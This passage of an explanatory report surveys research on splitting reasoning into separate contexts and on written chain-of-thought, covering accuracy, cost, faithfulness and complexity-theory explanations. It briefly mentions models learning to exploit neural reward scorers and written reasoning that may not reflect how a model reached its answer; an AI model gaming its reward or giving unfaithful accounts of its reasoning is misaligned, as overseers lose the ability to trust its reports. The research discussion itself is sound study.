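A year later, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues at Google introduced least-to-most prompting, in which a model lists simpler subproblems and solves them in order. They tested it on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "look thrice after jump" that the model must turn into a sequence of actions. On commands longer than its examples, the model got at least 99 per cent right, compared with 16 per cent with ordinary chain of thought. The model could still see its earlier answers as it worked through the subproblems, so the experiment tested breaking a problem down but not isolating the pieces.

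Ought had chosen scientific literature review as a task that should divide well into smaller questions. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help them can ask of each study whether it was a randomised trial, whether its subjects were similar to them, and whether it had obvious flaws. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues at Ought had people inspect a chain of model calls, find the step that failed, and split it further. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent at describing the placebo in a medical trial, and from 38 to 69 per cent on questions about language-processing papers. These gains are relative to less finely divided versions of the same programs, and they include the effect of people's repairs.

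### The price of separate contexts

The cleanest measurement of the predicted cost comes from Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They wanted written reasoning that was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model really reached its answer. With one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, they compared three ways of writing it:

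1. **Chain of thought:** the model reasons step by step in one continuous text.
2. **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** the model writes subquestions and answers them, still in one text.
3. **Factored decomposition:** the model writes subquestions and answers each in a fresh context that doesn't contain the original question. It puts those answers into any subquestions that depend on them, and finally answers the original question from the whole list.

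For example, to determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the factored version separately looks up the year each band formed (1996 and 2004) and then compares the dates.

The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, by inserting a mistake into it, and by adding a bias to the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. Higher numbers are better in every column, and a score of zero on the bias test means the bias did no harm.

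| Method | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | Change in accuracy under bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no written reasoning | 79.7 | – | – | −10.5 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6 | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8 | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 |

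Factored decomposition scored 4.2 points lower than ordinary chain of thought and gave about 30 per cent more wrong answers. Writing the reasoning as subquestions accounted for 0.4 points of the drop, which could easily be chance with this many questions, and moving the subquestions into separate contexts accounted for the other 3.8. Chain of thought had gained 6.3 points over answering directly, and factored decomposition kept only a third of that gain. On elementary science questions it scored 85.7 per cent, below the 88.0 per cent the model got with no written reasoning.

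In return, the model was much harder to mislead. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought but by 9.2 with factored decomposition, presumably because the model answered the subquestions in contexts that never contained the suggestion. The tests can show that the answer depends more on the written reasoning, but not that the text is a complete account of the model's reasoning.

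Some errors had the same source as in Ought's film reviews. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, failed to get an answer, and asked it again. It had not been specially trained to split questions, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that such training might change the trade-off. A loss of 4.2 points matters, but it's far from the total failure that Yudkowsky expected of workers without context. However, these questions were fairly short and very different from a task like inventing an algorithm.

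### A million small steps, and a few hard ones

On very long tasks, splitting the reasoning can make success possible. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Language models that write out the whole solution in one go do well with up to five or six disks but fail almost every time with more.

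In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call gave the model only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any alternative.

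Voting is what makes this work. If each call is right with probability p, its errors are independent, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of getting all s moves right with a winning margin of k votes is

P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

Suppose p is 0.99. Without voting (k = 1), a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. A margin of three votes raises the chance to about 34 per cent, and a margin of four raises it to about 99 per cent, using roughly four calls per move. Pieces larger than one move would cost more, because whole sequences of moves would have to match before they could win a vote. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each call 100 moves multiplies the expected cost by about 2.7, and giving it 1,000 moves does so by about 23,000.

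The result depends on a good deal of help from the researchers, who supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could think of one, which was the subject of the Ramanujan argument. The choice of comparison also matters, because MAKER is far more expensive than a model that is allowed to write a short program that prints every move. A person would also find it hard to use the legibility. Anyone can check a single move, but checking them all at five seconds each would take more than 1,400 hours.

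*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that the same method breaks down on a puzzle with far fewer moves. In Checkers Jumping, the player must swap two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one-move-at-a-time splitting failed beyond n = 11, or 143 moves. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If the model has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the right move, a three-vote margin gives the right answer 23 per cent of the time and a ten-vote margin less than 2 per cent. Each call starts afresh from the current position, so later calls cannot detect the mistake and go back.

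They responded by making the pieces bigger. Where the votes disagreed, the model planned eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, and the system chose by vote among the overlapping plans. With this change, o4-mini reached n = 13, or 195 moves. The hard moves differed between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggested that a mixture of models might also get past them.

### Many contexts against one at equal compute

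By 2025, developers were routinely dividing work among several "agents," each a model with its own context. These systems often beat a single model, but they also did more computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, gave both sides the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes before it answers. The questions required chaining several facts together. In one of their designs, a planner split the question into roughly independent subtasks for workers to solve in parallel, and in another the workers took the steps in order. A further call then combined the results. These are average accuracies across four models and two datasets:

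| Thinking tokens allowed | One context (%) | Parallel subtasks (%) | Steps in order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 36.9 | 37.9 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.3 | 38.9 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 39.6 | 38.6 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 38.7 |

This is close to a direct measurement of R. One context needed a budget of 500 tokens to reach 39 per cent, and the parallel design needed between 2,000 and 5,000, so R was between 4 and 10. Neither split design reached 41.8 per cent, even with ten times the budget that one context needed. The split designs did better on average with 100 tokens, but the models then produced hardly any useful reasoning.

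Tran and Kiela explain the gap with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything in the single context, and M is a set of messages written from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises. The theorem assumes a reader who makes perfect use of C, and real models don't. When the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the words in the context with random ones, working through the steps in separate calls became better than using one context.

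Other comparisons of multi-agent systems mostly concern debate, where several agents discuss the same question. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) calculates that if five agents answer a question and then each reads the other four answers and replies, they use as many tokens as 20 separate answers from one model, assuming prompts are about as long as answers. In one study that he reanalyses, single answers were right 67.0 per cent of the time and debate raised this to 71.5, but a simple majority vote among the first five answers reached 74.7. Across nine published studies, multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 points below baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget, so much of the apparent gain from teamwork came from extra computation.

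Splitting is more worthwhile when the input is too long for a model to use well. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored a long text outside the model's context and had GPT-5 write code that cut it up and sent pieces to the smaller GPT-5 mini. One of their tests requires labelling nearly every entry in a text of 131,000 tokens. Plain GPT-5 scored 44 at $0.14 per task, and the recursive version scored 56 at $0.43. Another test requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a shorter text. Plain GPT-5 scored 0.1 at $0.16 per task, and the recursive version scored 58 at $0.33.

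Some of that came from the code. Without any calls to the smaller model, the same system scored 36 on the labelling test and 43.9 on the pairs test, so the calls added 20 and 14 points respectively. On the pairs test, the score rose from hopeless to useful for twice the money, which makes the extra cost hard to call a tax.

### Which tasks divide cheaply

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of practical tasks, with the same tools and a matched limit on total work. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.9 per cent for the single agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, compared with 28.2 per cent for the coordinated team and 17.0 per cent for a team whose members didn't communicate.

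The records of individual runs show why. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations, and none needed the others' findings to start. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. For the same task, the team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

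Difficulty alone doesn't predict the result. Kim and colleagues gave the two domains almost the same complexity score, 0.41 for finance and 0.42 for planning, but the domains differed in how much each step depended on the one before. They also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. On repairing real software, a single agent averaged 52.2 per cent and the coordinated team 50.6, but that difference means little with only 20 tasks per configuration.

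Isolating subproblems can also help a model learn. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small networks to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit. One network received the entire written calculation at each step, and the other received only the current subproblem. Both were nearly perfect on expressions like those in training. When the calculation was 25 to 50 per cent longer than any in training, accuracy fell to 24.5 per cent for the network given the entire calculation and stayed at 99.3 per cent for the other.

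The network that saw the whole calculation had learned shortcuts. If an earlier number always happened to match the final answer in training, the network could copy that number instead of learning the rule. Isolating each subproblem hid these coincidences. But the researchers generated the subproblems themselves, so the isolated network never had to work out how to divide an unfamiliar question.

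In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that any computable problem splits recursively into subproblems that need far less context than the whole. For a calculation of T steps, each context needs to be only about as long as the input plus a multiple of log T. Division is therefore always possible in principle, though not necessarily efficient. The proof breaks a computation into questions about single moments, such as what symbol a simulated computer has in one memory cell at one step.

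The answer to such a question depends on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, and each of those depends on three cells in the step before. Going back 20 steps involves only 441 different questions, but a system that doesn't store its answers would have to answer the earliest ones about 3.5 billion times. Storing the answers avoids most of this repetition. A person could then check any of the 441 answers quickly and still have no idea what the program was for, as Yudkowsky had feared.

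## How much did writing out the steps raise performance?

The experiments in which people or models each saw one piece of a problem tested a strict form of readable reasoning. A looser form, in which a single model writes out its work in one continuous text before answering, spread much faster. Researchers didn't require that a stranger be able to check each step in isolation. This looser form raised scores on mathematics and programming so much that developers now build their leading models around it.

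### Asking for the steps

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) tried to get around the transformer's fixed number of layers by training models to write intermediate work, such as the digits and carries of long addition, on a "scratchpad" before the result. The training sums had up to eight digits. On sums with nine or ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones. The scratchpad also raised accuracy from 31.8 to 50.7 per cent on evaluating polynomials, and from 20 to 41.5 per cent on predicting the output of small artificial Python programs.

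Writing out the steps didn't always help. When Nye and colleagues moved to programs written by people, with only 374 training problems, the model that traced each line got 5 per cent right, while the one that answered directly got 10 per cent. Tracing did better after they added more training data, including programs written by a model.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models could write useful steps without extra training. They put eight example questions in the prompt, either with only the answers or with the reasoning as well. One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. After examples with only answers, the model replied 27. After examples with reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Writing out the steps let the model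 put down the 3 and then add 6 to it, instead of having to do both sums before writing anything.

Written steps can also show where an answer went wrong. In another problem, a customer's $40 grocery order has a 25 per cent fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip. A version of Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) wrote that 125 per cent of $40 is $50, added $3 and answered $53. The steps show that it left out the tip, which the answer alone would not reveal. The 540-billion-parameter version included the tip and answered $57.

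Both problems resemble those in GSM8K, a test made up of grade-school word problems. Wei and colleagues found that the gain there depended heavily on the size of the model:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answer only (%) | With written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 family | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
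| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The smallest models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a gain at roughly 100 billion parameters, although in their own figures written steps tripled the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score, to 29.9 per cent. That easily beat the score of a PaLM nearly nine times its size without steps. No PaLM model reached 29.9 per cent without steps, so the cost ratio R at that score was zero.

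The steps were also mostly sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model reached the right answer, and found that only two had done so by luck. Writing out the steps helped little on problems that needed a single operation, and the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on these fell from 90.9 to 88.8 per cent.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write a response, then fed that response back to it and asked for the final answer. This raised a GPT-3 model's score from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K, and from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on an easier set of arithmetic problems. With eight examples that included no reasoning, the same model scored only 15.6 per cent on GSM8K.

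Some of the other gains Kojima and colleagues reported are less impressive than they look. On a task of tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, accuracy rose from 12.8 to 91.4 per cent. But when they used a different phrase to ask for the answer, the model scored 53.8 per cent without any steps, about what guessing would give. On one commonsense test, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent.

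### Training a model to reason at length

Prompting relies on whatever reasoning a model has picked up from human text. Developers of "reasoning models" also use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the models write long reasoning that ends in correct answers. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, but said little about its training.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a much fuller account of the models they built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They started from a base model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it into a model called R1-Zero by repeating these steps:

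1. Take 32 questions with answers that a program can check, such as maths problems with a definite result or coding problems with test cases.
2. Have the model write 16 responses to each question, with the reasoning first and the answer last. A response could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536.
3. Reward each response for a correct final answer, and also for putting the reasoning between the required markers.
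4. Compare each response's reward, r, with the rewards of all 16 responses to the same question:

   A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

5. Adjust the network so that the tokens in responses with a positive A become more likely and those in responses with a negative A become less likely. Two limits keep any single adjustment small and stop the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

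Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all of them have the right format. A correct response gets an A of about 1.73, and a wrong one gets about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every response scores the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore learns most from questions it sometimes gets right. It wrote about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 rounds.

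This is outcome-based training, since it doesn't score the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues avoided using another neural network to score the reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit such scorers. They also skipped the usual first stage of imitating human solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back. Ought had described outcome-based training as the main competitive threat to systems with understandable parts. In this case, the training produced a model that wrote out far more of its reasoning, though with no guarantee that the text would stay easy to read.

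Researchers usually tested these models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard exam for strong high-school students. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. Early summaries, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0 instead of 77.9. The prompt told the model from the start of training to reason before answering, so the rise shows how much the model gained by learning to use written steps well, not how much it gained from writing them at all.

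R1-Zero's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although Guo and colleagues never rewarded length. Words such as "wait," "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Both length and accuracy jumped after round 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length. The reinforcement learning took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which they price at $202,000, excluding the cost of the base model.

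OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on the same exam for o1, for an early version called o1-preview, and for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time:

| Model | One attempt (%) | Most common of 64 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

GPT-4o also wrote out some steps, as chat models usually did by 2024 when given a maths problem. The table therefore mostly compares short reasoning with long, trained reasoning. It also shows that more computation alone can't explain the gain. Taking a vote among 64 attempts improved GPT-4o's score by only about four points, leaving it far behind a single attempt by o1. When OpenAI had o1 make 1,000 attempts and used a trained scorer to choose among them, accuracy reached 93 per cent.

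OpenAI also plotted o1's accuracy on this exam against the computation it used in training and in answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both cases, but the computation was on a logarithmic scale, so each similar gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount.

### How much training the reasoning replaced

A developer could have raised scores without long reasoning by training a bigger model on more data. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, written almost a year after o1's release by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how much more training compute this would have taken. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their training compute, found the compute at which an ordinary model would match o1, and divided it by the compute used to train GPT-4o.

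On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the answer was about nine. Teaching o1 to reason had probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute. If it added the full 20 per cent, the ratio for training is

R(training) = 1.2 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.13

So the model that reasons in text cost about an eighth as much to train as an ordinary model with the same score.

The ratio for answering questions goes the other way. Epoch AI found that turning on extended thinking made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If o1's increase was similar, its answers would cost 10 to 20 times as much as short ones from GPT-4o. The bigger rival's answers would cost more than GPT-4o's too. If its developer had spent the extra training compute equally on size and data, it would be three times as large, and each token would cost about three times as much. That gives

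R(answering) ≈ 10 ÷ 3 to 20 ÷ 3, or about 3 to 7

Whether the reasoning model is cheaper overall then depends on how much people use it. Let T be the compute that went into training GPT-4o, c the compute for one of its short answers, and N the number of questions. Taking 15 as the multiple for long reasoning, the two totals are equal when

1.2T + 15cN = 9T + 3cN

which happens when cN is 0.65T. By then the reasoning model has spent nearly ten times as much compute on answering as GPT-4o took to train. Up to that point it is the cheaper system, and after it the bigger model is. The calculation assumes that someone could build the bigger model at all, and Epoch AI notes that for the largest gains there may not be enough training data.

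These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimated that the gain for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together was equivalent to between 1 and 100 times the training compute, with a middle value of about 10. It had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. The estimate also depends on how long the model thinks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would mean roughly threefold from each.

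More reinforcement learning could in principle raise scores without lengthening the answers, but Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this is inefficient. Using results from OpenAI's reasoning models, he found that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train reasoning in o3 as in its predecessor, o1. By Ord's estimate, that would raise scores about as much as letting the model think three times as long. Developers could make such large increases because they had started with very little reinforcement learning. Ord expected further increases to become impractical soon, so that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning,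 which would make every answer more expensive.

### The price in tokens, money and time

Developers now usually let customers choose how much a model reasons. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at each of its five effort settings on an index that combines several benchmarks. Between the lowest setting and the highest, the model's output grew from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and its score rose from 58 to 66, or about 2.3 points for each doubling of output. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

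OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis gives it 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at both high and the next setting up, and 57 at the maximum. The index has changed over time, so these scores aren't comparable with Fable's above. The low-effort score also doesn't measure performance without written reasoning, because none of the five settings listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* turns reasoning off.

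Models vary a lot in how much text they produce to reach a given score. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 and Astra at maximum effort on the same version of the index. They scored the same, but Fable used 78,000 output tokens per task and Astra used 27,000. Both companies charged $50 per million output tokens, so the output cost $3.90 per task for Fable and $1.35 for Astra. The full cost per task was $7.63 for Fable and $3.26 for Astra, and most of the rest was presumably for text the models read. Token counts also exclude any computation that produces no text, such as the looped layers that Fortune reported in Astra.

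Prices fall quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the next version's output at $40 per million tokens, a fifth less than the version before. A newer model may also need less effort to perform as well as an older one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 at high effort ranked above Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, another of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks. Opus 5 cost $10.41 per task, and Fable 5 cost $22.30.

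The delay is harder to reduce, because a model writes its tokens one after another. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 19.2 minutes per task at maximum effort, compared with a median of 13.1 minutes for similar models. That is too slow for a program that has to react within a second. Astra's 27,000 tokens are about 20,000 words, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 80 minutes to read them.

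### Where written steps do little

Most of these results come from mathematics, science and programming, where answers are easy to check. To see how far the gains extended, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers for *To CoT or not to CoT?* On average, written steps added 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

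They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and got similar results. Chain of thought raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, but barely changed them on reading comprehension or questions about everyday situations. On MMLU, a large exam covering dozens of subjects, up to 95 per cent of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues also split the mathematical and logical problems into planning a solution and carrying it out. Writing out the steps helped mostly with carrying it out, and results there improved further when the model wrote the plan as a formal program and passed it to an ordinary solver. They also pointed out that even the 0.7-point gain on other tasks overstates the benefit of chain of thought, because chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer.

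The results above come from prompting, and later reasoning models seem to help on a wider range of tasks. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on every benchmark in its collection that allowed it. About 10 per cent showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five points. Guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction were two of the tasks that improved little. These figures probably overstate how widely reasoning helps, because people tend to build benchmarks from tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to train a reasoning model on.

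### Where they do harm

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks on which written reasoning lowers models' performance. They tested models with and without chain of thought on six psychology tasks that people do worse on when they have to think in words.

In the first task, a model sees 15 strings of letters produced by a hidden set of rules and has to say whether a new string follows the same rules. People can learn to do this without being able to state the rules. On a set of 440 problems, GPT-4o answering at once was right 94.0 per cent of the time and o1-preview 57.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Because these are different models, it is fairer to compare GPT-4o with and without written steps. On the full set of 4,400 problems, writing out the steps lowered its accuracy from 87.5 to 64.4 per cent. Accuracy fell less for most other models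 and did not fall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This is close to the kind of case the critics of 2019 to 2022 had in mind, in which a system can make a judgment but can't put it into words. Face recognition is another such case. The models saw one photograph and had to find the same person among five people who all fitted the same verbal description. All six models did worse when they wrote out their steps, although for one the drop could have been due to chance. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0 to 51.2 per cent.

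The third task suggests that written steps can lower performance because of what the model reasons about. GPT-4o had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, going through the list repeatedly with feedback. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, and each had a unique licence plate. Answering directly, GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to get the whole list right. With written steps it needed 12.5, and often never succeeded, because it kept looking for a general rule and got stuck at eight out of ten. When Liu and colleagues firmly told it to match the licence plates, it did as well with steps as without.

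On the other three tasks, the effects seen in people didn't reliably appear in models. When judging whether two statements contradict each other, GPT-4o improved from about 53 to 94 per cent with written steps on one set of statements, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got five points worse. Steps mostly helped models choose the best of four flats from a long list of features, a task people do badly because they can't remember all the features. Steps made no clear difference when models judged how far a glass can tilt before the water reaches the rim. Since Liu and colleagues picked tasks where they expected harm, their results don't show how common harm is. Sprague and colleagues' averages suggest that, outside mathematics and logic, small gains and losses roughly cancel out.

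Newer models still show some of these problems. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant, but hurt on simple physics and some trick questions about wording, where models sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on questions about what other people believe, longer reasoning was associated with more failures. Hard questions could cause both, but limiting the number of thinking tokens also improved the results, so at least some of the harm came from the length. Neither paper used the same tasks as Liu and colleagues, so it remains unclear whether the models of late 2026 would still do badly on hidden rules and faces.

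Reasoning can also keep a model from using its tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with access to tools did worse when it thought first. In one, it worked through a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, when without thinking it would have run the code. In another, it concluded that a document was unavailable without ever searching for it.

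A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises as the reasoning gets longer, then falls. On trivial questions, reasoning models may write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models and do barely any better. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a result by Wu and colleagues that the best length of reasoning for a given problem gets shorter as models become more capable.

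## Why did written steps help?

These gains have two main explanations, and both could be right. One is that writing lets a transformer do more computation in sequence than its layers alone allow. The other is that writing lets a model connect facts that rarely appear together in its training text. Neither explanation requires the text to be readable to people, so researchers have tested whether meaningless text works as well.

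### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose a ball starts under the first of five cups in a row, and someone swaps the cups in these positions, in this order: 1 and 3, 3 and 4, 2 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, 3 and 5, 1 and 4. Where is the ball now?

A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap produces 3, 4, 4, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5. To write each number, it needs only the previous number and the next swap. The work per number stays the same however many swaps there are, so even a network with few layers can follow the ball through thousands of swaps if it makes no mistakes.

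A model that must answer immediately has to do all its work in one pass. Each layer of a transformer uses the results of the layer below, at its own position in the text and at earlier positions, so results only move up through the layers. If each layer handles one swap, a four-layer network runs out of layers after the fourth swap, when the ball is in position 2.

A cleverer method is to merge swaps without knowing where the ball is. The first two swaps together move whatever is in position 1 to position 4, whatever is in 4 to 3, and whatever is in 3 to 1. One layer could merge the eight swaps into four such rearrangements, the next could merge those into two, and a third could merge the last two. If each merge takes one layer, then

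layers needed = log₂(number of swaps)

which is 3 for eight swaps and 10 for 1,024. By this method, 60 layers would be enough for more swaps than any text could hold. But training has to find the method, and the network has to keep track of whole rearrangements, of which five cups have 120. The written method needs only one number from 1 to 5.

Writing a number down gets around the limit on layers because the model reads it back as input to its first layer. Even if computing the number took every layer, the model can use all of them again for the next step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe an "effective depth" that grows with the length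 of the written solution.

### What the theorems prove

To make this argument exact, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which pass bits through simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. The usual question is how large or deep a circuit must become as the length of its input, n, increases. "Polynomial" growth is growth no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². The circuits in this table may have only polynomially many gates:

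| Class | What can solve the problems in it |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates take any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits with extra gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1 |
| NC¹ | Circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows like log n |
| L | Programs whose working memory grows like log n |
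| P | Programs whose running time is polynomial |

Leaving aside a technicality about using different circuits for different input lengths, each class contains all the classes above it in the table.

Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a transformer answering at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they asked what written steps add. With about log n steps, where n is the length of the input, a transformer still can't get beyond L, and they knew of no concrete problem for which so few steps would help. With about n steps, it can imitate any machine that has a fixed set of states and updates its state as it reads, which is enough to follow the ball. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P. The results about what a transformer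 can do assume a slightly modified transformer. They show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training would find them.

Feng and colleagues studied two more familiar tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They kept the numbers small by using only remainders after division by a fixed prime. They proved that, under a standard assumption, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer every such problem directly unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. But a transformer of constant size, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations, can write out the full solution. The solution is in ordinary mathematical notation, so here a person can read the steps that add depth.

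The assumption is that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. The theorems place one-pass transformers inside TC⁰ and show that written steps let them solve certain problems in NC¹ or P, but this is a gain only if those problems are outside TC⁰. The example of the cups depends on the same assumption, because following five objects through a list of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC¹, as Barrington proved in 1986. Almost all complexity theorists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it. In August 2026, nobody knew whether TC⁰ circuits, designed separately for each input length, could solve everything in NEXP, the vast class that came up in the theory of debate.

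Li and colleagues also have a result that needs no unproved assumption. If the precision of a network's numbers stays fixed however long the input is, the network can solve only problems in AC⁰ in one pass. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits can't determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones, but a transformer can do so by writing a running "odd" or "even" after each bit.

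The assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different concerns the depth of circuits, not the running time of programs, so a surprisingly fast algorithm for some hard problem wouldn't by itself overturn it. A faster program gives no general way to replace a circuit of logarithmic depth with one of fixed depth. Some fast algorithms would even help to prove separations of this kind, because known theorems show that their existence implies that certain problems need large circuits.

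Even if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, the theorems apply only to inputs above some length, and they don't give that length. The 60-layer network that merges swaps could be correct on every list anyone would give it. Showing that the limit matters at ordinary lengths therefore requires experiments.

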